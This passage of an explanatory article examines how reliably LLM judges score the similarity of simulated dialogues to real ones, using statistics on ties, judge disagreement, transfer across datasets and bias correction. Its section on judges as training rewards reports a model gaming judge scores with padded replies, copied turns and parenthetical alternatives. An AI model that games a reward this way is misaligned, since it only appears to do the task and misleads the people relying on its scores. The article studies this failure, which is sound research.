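Both of these checks left out pairs to which the judge gave equal scores, which can make a judge look much better than it is. For example, if a judge gives both simulations the same score in 90 of 100 pairs and ranks the other ten correctly, its agreement with people is 100% when ties are excluded, even though it does not rank most of the pairs.

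In a less extreme and more realistic case, suppose that 30% of the pairs in Mehri and colleagues' evaluation had equal scores and that people would see a difference in each of those ties. If we broke the judge's ties by tossing a coin, its agreement with people over all the pairs would be 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 77%. The researchers don't report how many pairs they excluded for having equal scores, so the real correction could be larger or smaller.

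When a judge gives two simulations the same score, it is right if people can't tell which is better either. A study that leaves out tied pairs misses these cases of agreement between the judge and people. To find such cases, researchers need to show raters some of the tied pairs and let them answer that neither is better.

Li and colleagues did give raters a tie option, which makes the judge's 45.6% agreement with them on one-point gaps hard to interpret. The judge had always scored one answer higher on these pairs, so it could never match a human tie. If the researchers counted human ties as disagreements and people called a tie on 30% of these pairs, guessing would agree with people only 35% of the time, and the judge would have done better than that. But if they dropped human ties or counted them as half right, guessing would score 50%, and the judge would have shown no skill on these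 pairs.

The paper doesn't specify which method the researchers used. They apparently did not simply count ties as errors, because 33.3% of 300 is 100 pairs, and 74.5% of 100 is not a whole number.

### Strict and lenient judges

Li and colleagues had three judges score the same answers with the same prompt, and the judges used the scale very differently. When GPT-4.1 knew only the name of the person it was playing, its answers averaged 3.27 from GPT-4o, 2.21 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.60 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the averages for all eight methods, over 100 people and 30,355 questions:

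| Information given to the simulator | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 3.27 | 2.21 | 2.60 |
| Short Wikipedia profile | 3.31 | 2.17 | 2.62 |
| Long Wikipedia excerpt | 3.39 | 2.19 | 2.67 |
| 100 past answers in date order | 3.24 | 2.50 | 2.80 |
| 500 past answers in date order | 3.31 | 2.58 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 past answers in date order | 3.34 | 2.62 | 2.86 |
| 100 past answers on related questions | 3.52 | 2.61 | 2.94 |
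| 50 related and 50 recent answers | 3.54 | 2.58 | 2.97 |

A constant difference between judges' scores can change what passes a cut-off but not the rankings, as with the judge that scored every pair one point too high. A developer who accepted any method with an average score of at least 3 would accept all eight with GPT-4o as the judge and none with either of the other judges.

The judges agree on some of the ranking. All three rank the method with 100 related answers second and score it well above the name alone. Claude and Gemini also place every method that uses past interviews above every method that doesn't. The Spearman correlation between their rankings is 0.80, and the correlation between GPT-4o's and Gemini's is 0.71.

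The correlation between GPT-4o and Claude is only 0.38 because the gap between their scores varies by method. GPT-4o scores the long Wikipedia excerpt 1.20 points higher than Claude, but 1,000 past answers only 0.72 points higher. These gaps differ by 0.48 points, more than the 0.30 points between GPT-4o's best and worst methods. As a result, the Wikipedia excerpt ranks third with GPT-4o and seventh with Claude, and 100 answers in date order rank last with GPT-4o and fifth with Claude.

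The human check can't settle this disagreement, since Li and colleagues don't say which judge's scores they used to choose the pairs. A more useful sample would include answers that GPT-4o and Claude rank in opposite orders, much as Lavi and colleagues chose triplets on which their two measures disagreed.

Scores for whole conversations vary with the judge, too. *MirrorBench* used several models to judge GPT-4o's simulated users on Chatbot Arena, and the average similarity ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, with the highest score coming from GPT-4o itself. The paper recommends using several judges, but its rater study covers only Claude Sonnet 4, so the correlations with experts don't apply to the other judges.

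### The case for small checks

Despite these faults, such a check is worth doing. At the reading pace of Hua and colleagues' students, one person could read 100 pairs of simulations, each with its original dialogue, in about 11 hours. A check of that size is enough to reveal that a prompt has reversed the scale, or that the judge rewards politeness regardless of how the real user behaved.

Large gaps between scores also seem dependable. When scores differed by three points or more, agreement was above 93% in the checks by Mehri and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Such a judge can be useful to a developer who wants to find the worst simulations in a batch or confirm a big improvement.

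Mistakes on individual pairs may matter little when a study averages over many conversations. Suppose that simulator A is closer to the real user than simulator B in 60% of 700 conversations, and that the judge picks the closer one 80% of the time, whichever it is. The judge will prefer A in

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%

of the conversations. It understates A's lead but still finds it, since 56% of 700 is more than three standard errors above an even split.

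This works only if the mistakes don't favour one simulator. Suppose instead that the judge likes long messages and B writes them. It is right 70% of the time when A is closer and 90% of the time when B is. Its overall accuracy is 78%, almost the same as before, but it now prefers A in only

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 46%

of the conversations, so B appears to win. More conversations would only make the wrong result look more certain. Researchers can detect this at no extra cost by reporting agreement separately for the pairs in which people preferred A and those in which they preferred B.

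Mehri and colleagues don't report this split, but their check still limits how much such a bias could matter. The judge and the researchers disagreed on 12 of the 100 pairs. Even if all 12 mistakes favoured the trained model, they would have raised its share of wins in that sample by only 12 percentage points. An improvement as large as the one from 3.41 to 4.95 would probably remain after correcting for a bias of that size, but the smaller gain from 3.41 to 3.57, which the researchers got by using judge scores as the training reward, might not.

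## What a passed check does not establish

A check with human raters shows how closely a judge agrees with them on the items they rated. Developers then use the judge on other items, and sometimes train models to get higher scores from it. Agreement can fall sharply in either case. Even where it holds, the judge may agree with the wrong people, or for reasons that have little to do with similarity.

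### A judge as a training reward

The clearest failure comes from *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, which trained a small model to predict the next turn in everyday conversations. Its judges compared single replies, so the experiment did not test turn order.

Before training, the researchers compared the judges' scores with human annotations of 50 samples on four measures. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave scores that correlated with the human annotations at only 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style. The correlations were above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and for completeness (whether a reply keeps the information in the real one). They therefore used meaning and completeness as rewards and dropped intention and style.

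A correlation of 0.5 on 50 samples is a weak basis for training, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68. Claude was also too expensive to use as the training judge, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model whose scores had correlated with Claude's at above 0.5 on 100 samples. They report correlations with people's scores only for Claude.

Two correlations of 0.5 in a chain guarantee very little. If a is the correlation between people and Claude, and b the correlation between Claude and Qwen, the correlation between people and Qwen can lie anywhere in the range

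ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

When a and b are both 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's scores and people's ratings can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25 if Qwen's departures from Claude's scores were unrelated to people's ratings.

During training, the model wrote 16 replies to each conversation. The judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 on meaning and from 0 to 1 on completeness, and training favoured the replies that scored higher than the others in their group. In one version, the model wrote its reasoning before each reply. The total score rose to about 1.4 out of 2 without reasoning and about 1.8 with it.

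But the replies got worse. They were very long, kept reaffirming details, included needless questions and copied recent turns word for word. Some offered several alternatives in parentheses, presumably because one might match. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, new tricks appeared.

Two annotators then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time.

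| Training | Win rate against real replies | Average log-probability of real replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | −3.56 |
| Judge scores, without reasoning | 0% | −4.4 |
| Judge scores, with reasoning | 0% | −10.2 |
| Real replies, without reasoning | 47.25% | −1.72 |
| Real replies, with reasoning | 49.75% | −1.24 |

The two bottom rows show the alternative that the researchers recommend, which uses no judge. It trains the model to give a higher probability to what the person really said. If x is the conversation so far, y the real reply and z the model's written reasoning, the model learns to increase the average of log p(y | x, z) over the reasoning it produces. Reasoning is therefore rewarded only if it makes the real reply more probable. The average is a lower bound on log p(y | x), the log-probability of the real reply.

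The log-probabilities favour the models trained on them, so the win rates are better evidence. The gap between 47.25% and 49.75% could easily be luck, but a fall from 36.5% to 0% is too large to be explained that way.

The annotators, though, judged naturalness rather than similarity. A long, fussy reply can contain everything in the real one and still sound unnatural. In that case, the high completeness score is correct, and the mistake is using completeness as the goal. This defence of the score doesn't cover replies that list several alternatives.

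The check with 50 samples missed all this because those samples contained ordinary replies. If the judge's scores and people's ratings correlate at 0.5 among ordinary replies to the same conversation, picking the highest-scoring of 16 replies would raise the human rating by about 0.9 standard deviations on average (0.5 × 1.77, since the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean). The judge could therefore be useful for choosing among existing replies. But training repeats the selection for hundreds of steps, until the replies look nothing like the ones people rated and the original correlation no longer applies.

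A stronger judge would help, since the tricks worked less well on Claude. But it is safer to have people rate the model's new replies at intervals during training, and to stop training when the judge's scores rise and the people's ratings don't.

### Other dialogues and other judges

Agreement can also change when nobody is trying to raise the score. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset of conversations, such as tutoring sessions and support chats, written by professional scriptwriters. Language models proposed a next turn at each point, and five annotators rated how closely each proposal matched the scriptwriter's turn in content, from 1 to 5, and in style. The paper is mainly about dialogue quality, but its content rating is a similarity score for single replies.

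The researchers collected the same ratings for LLM Arena, a set of chatbot conversations, and for Topical-Chat, in which people talk about set subjects. These are the correlations between several automatic measures and the human content ratings:

| Measure | UPHELD | LLM Arena | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| LLM judge, 1 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
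| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

A developer who checked these measures on UPHELD would choose embeddings over the yes-or-no judge, but one who checked them on Topical-Chat would choose the judge. Subasic and colleagues trained two statistical models on UPHELD, a random forest and a support vector machine, to combine the other measures. The random forest did best on UPHELD and worst on both of the other datasets, while the support vector machine transferred well.

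The type of dialogue may not be the only cause. UPHELD includes random replies and paraphrases of the scriptwriter's turn, which are easy to score, whereas every proposal in the other two datasets came from GPT-4o. The lack of easy items could explain why the embeddings did worse on those two datasets, but not why the yes-or-no judge did better on Topical-Chat.

The judges' prompts also partly explain their poor results on UPHELD. The annotators' instructions capped the score at 3 if a reply contained all the right information but added more detail. The prompt for the 1-to-5 judge had no such rule, so a wordy reply could deserve a 5 under the judge's prompt and a 3 under the annotators' instructions. One variant of the yes-or-no judge, which reached only 0.23, was asked whether the reply seemed natural and human, which is a different question from the one the annotators answered. But the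 mismatch is not the whole explanation, because when the researchers gave the judge the annotators' instructions, its correlation for content was 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 of their best prompt.

*Style over Substance*, by Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, reports a worse result for judges assessing the quality, not the similarity, of social conversations among several people. Judges including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash barely agreed with people, with kappas of about 0.11 to 0.17. The judges detected when a conversation went wildly off topic, but they favoured utterances that sounded like an AI assistant over natural ones. A similarity judge with the same bias could favour a polished imitation of a blunt speaker over an accurate one.

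A judge can still agree with people when a conversation has more than two speakers. *MultiTalk* (2026) also covers multi-party conversation, in speech, and the scores from its better judge had Spearman correlations of 0.84 or more with people's scores on 100 samples. Those samples came from five systems, so part of the correlation may reflect the judge's ability to tell good systems from bad ones.

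*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports good agreement on a narrower question. Two speech models talked to each other in assigned roles, such as doctor and patient, and the judge decided whether each had stayed in its role. Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of five human experts on 89.3% of 140 cases, while the experts agreed with one another on 77–88%.

The comparison slightly favors the judge, because a majority vote is less noisy than one expert. Suppose each expert is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), which is near the middle of the reported range. The majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time, so a sixth expert would match it on about 89% of cases. On these assumptions, the judge is about as good as one more expert, which is still a strong result.

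The judge may have done well because whether a doctor has behaved like a doctor is a fairly concrete question. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) found something similar when GPT-4o-mini judged medical students' practice consultations. The judge's clinical exam scores had an ICC with human evaluators of 0.85 at stations where the student only talked to a patient, but 0.41 over all stations, including those with documents to analyse. The human raters hardly agreed with one another on the naturalness, fluency and coherence of 12 dialogues, so no judge could have agreed well with them.

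A prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of how similar two dialogues are is closer to the vague end of this range. Scores might transfer better if the prompt asked whether the same problem came up, whether the same offer followed and whether the customer accepted it, but this is a guess until someone tests it on pairs of dialogues.

Changing the judge also requires a new check, even if the prompt and the dialogues stay the same. *MultiTalk* reports correlations with people of 0.73 to 0.77 for a second judge, well below those for the first. In the cases from Kim and colleagues where both speakers were meant to cooperate, Claude Opus 5 matched the experts 87.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78.8%. Developers who switch to a cheaper model, or whose supplier replaces an old one, can't assume that the earlier result still applies.

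### Speakers and outside observers

Human checks nearly always use raters who took no part in the conversation. Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026), in *ConvApparel*, asked the speakers themselves. Their participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot, which the researchers had sometimes made unhelpful on purpose. After each task, the participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. Outside raters and an LLM judge then tried to infer these feelings from the conversation.

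| Kendall's τ between | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and participants | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Outside raters and participants | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Judge and outside raters | 0.579 | 0.485 |

The judge was no worse than the outside raters at estimating what participants felt, but both did poorly. The judge and the outside raters agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the participants. A check against only the outside raters would have made the judge look reasonably accurate and hidden its poor agreement with the participants.

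Meshi and colleagues conclude that much of a person's experience doesn't show in the text. Some of the gap may instead arise because people differ in how readily they call themselves satisfied, and each participant rated only their own conversations, just four or five on average. With ordinary items, researchers can average out such differences by adding raters, but that isn't possible here because only one person had the experience being rated.

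Outsiders can judge similarity more easily than satisfaction, since anyone can read both transcripts. But a speaker may know which differences mattered. The customer with the cracked kettle may remember that she had to fight for a refund in one chat and that the company admitted fault first in the other, even if an observer sees the same refund twice. She may also know that a remark that reads as angry was a joke.

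Outside raters seem to be the right standard for sorting an archive, because outsiders will use the groups. That reason doesn't apply to a simulator that is supposed to copy a particular person. Mehri and colleagues, Li and colleagues, *MirrorBench* and *TwinVoice* all relied on raters other than the people being copied. A direct test would show participants one of their own chats with two simulations of it, and ask which simulation is closer to how they would have behaved. Outside raters and the judge would answer the same question. If the participants disagreed with both, better agreement between the judge and the outside raters would not make the simulator any more faithful.

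Outsiders also disagree with each other, as the clerk and the manager do over the kettle chats. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of code summaries and commit messages, found that combining ratings from people who disagree often makes language-model judges appear to equal or surpass humans.

### Right scores for the wrong reasons

A judge can match people's scores by tracking something that only correlates with similarity in the sample. For example, it might track dialogue length, since poor simulations of a customer may stop early.

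Partial correlation gives a way to test for this. If r is the correlation between the judge and people, and j and h are the correlations of each with how closely the lengths match, the correlation that remains with length held constant is

(r − jh) / √[(1 − j²)(1 − h²)].

If r is 0.55, j is 0.9 and h is 0.6, the result is (0.55 − 0.54)/√(0.19 × 0.64), or about 0.03. The seemingly moderate correlation came almost entirely from length. The same judge would be almost useless for comparing two simulators that both write the right amount.

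A classifier can pass a check on one simulator and fail on another. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human conversations from simulated ones, a different task from scoring similarity. When the simulated conversations in its training data came from a simulator that worked from a prompt alone, it was right every time on new conversations from that simulator. On conversations from a simulator trained on human data, it recognised only 4.1% as simulated. It had apparently learned features specific to the first simulator. Even a classifier that used only single words and word pairs reached 92% on the full mix of simulators, so the conversations contained many superficial clues.

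The style ratings in UPHELD are a subtler example. Embeddings mainly represent meaning, yet they correlated with people's ratings of style at 0.41. The LLM judges' scores also correlated with the style ratings, at 0.15 to 0.35, though their prompts didn't mention style. A plausible explanation is that replies that match in content tend to match in style too. The embeddings would probably do much worse on pairs with the same content but different styles.

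The best defence against false clues is to vary them separately from real similarity. A tester can pad one dialogue with small talk, or rewrite it in another style, and see whether the judge's score changes as people's ratings do. The two-by-two design does this for content and turn order. Some of the edits should be hidden from the developer while they write the prompt, because edits used to adjust the prompt can no longer test it. This method catches only the false clues that someone thought to test.

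Using separate scores for content, order, style and outcome instead of one overall score also makes it easier to catch a judge that gives high content marks to any two chats of equal length. But each score needs its own check, because the breakdown can look informative even when one score is close to noise. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Claude agreed with people much less about style than about meaning.

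### Correcting an average with human ratings

If the aim is to estimate an average, a developer can use a biased judge and correct for the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of human labels. For an average similarity score, the estimate is

(judge's mean on all pairs) − (judge's mean on the human-rated pairs − people's mean on the same pairs).

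Suppose a judge scores 10,000 pairs of real and simulated chats, with a mean of 3.6 out of 5. People rate 200 of the pairs, chosen at random. On those 200, the judge's mean is 3.5 and the people's mean is 3.1, so the judge scores 0.4 too high on average. The corrected mean for all 10,000 pairs is 3.6 − 0.4, or 3.2.

The correction also gives an honest margin of error. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

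1.96 × √(σ²_d/n + σ²_j/N),

where n is the number of human-rated pairs, N is the number of pairs that only the judge scores, σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between judge and people, and σ_j is that of the judge's scores. (Here N is close enough to 10,000.) If σ_d is 0.8 and σ_j is 1, the interval is 3.2 ± 0.11. The judge's scores alone would give 3.6 ± 0.02, which is very precise and wrong.

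The 200 human ratings alone, with a standard deviation of 1, would give 3.1 ± 0.14. Adding the judge narrows the margin about as much as another 100 human ratings would. This is useful, but it helps much less than one might expect from 10,000 automatic scores, because most of the margin still comes from the human sample. To get within 0.05 points, the developer would need about 1,160 human ratings with the judge and about 1,540 without it. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides general formulas for planning such samples.

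A poor judge can even make the estimate less precise. If its scores had a correlation of 0.4 with the human ratings, and both standard deviations were 1, the margin would grow to 0.15, wider than with the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, λ, that shrinks the judge's contribution when its scores carry little information. In the example, the estimate becomes 3.1 + λ × (3.6 − 3.5), which is 3.2 when λ is 1 and the human mean of 3.1 when λ is 0.

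Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests a judge is worth using for this purpose if its squared correlation with people's ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a squared correlation of about 0.46. Arawjo's software does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human ratings.

Arawjo also found that the correction is still needed when agreement is good. In simulations, testing for differences with raw judge scores produced false findings, and for many agreement statistics the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge's scores have little noise, so a small bias looks like a real difference. In one demonstration, a researcher relying on a real judge with "substantial agreement" would have published an entirely false result.

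Comparing simulators therefore requires human ratings for each one. Suppose the judge gives simulator A a mean score of 3.6 and simulator B 3.4, but the human ratings show that it overrates A by 0.4 and B by 0.1. The corrected means are 3.2 and 3.3, so B scores higher. Subtracting the same amount from both would have left A with the higher score.

All of this requires the human-rated pairs to be a random sample of the pairs in question. The 100 pairs that Mehri and colleagues used would not qualify, because they left out every pair with equal scores. Ratings of last year's simulator would not qualify either if the new one makes different mistakes. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction, so a developer shouldn't tune the judge's prompt on the same 200 pairs. The formula for the margin also assumes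 that the pairs are independent of one another, and the easiest way to arrange this is to use each dialogue only once.

The correction fixes the average error but not the errors in individual scores. Suppose the judge overrates reordered dialogues by 1.3 points and all others by 0.1, and a quarter of the pairs are reordered. Its average error is again 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from every score would leave the reordered pairs 0.9 too high and the others 0.3 too low. The ranking of the pairs would not change, so the judge's original mistakes would carry over into a training run or a clustering program that used the corrected scores.
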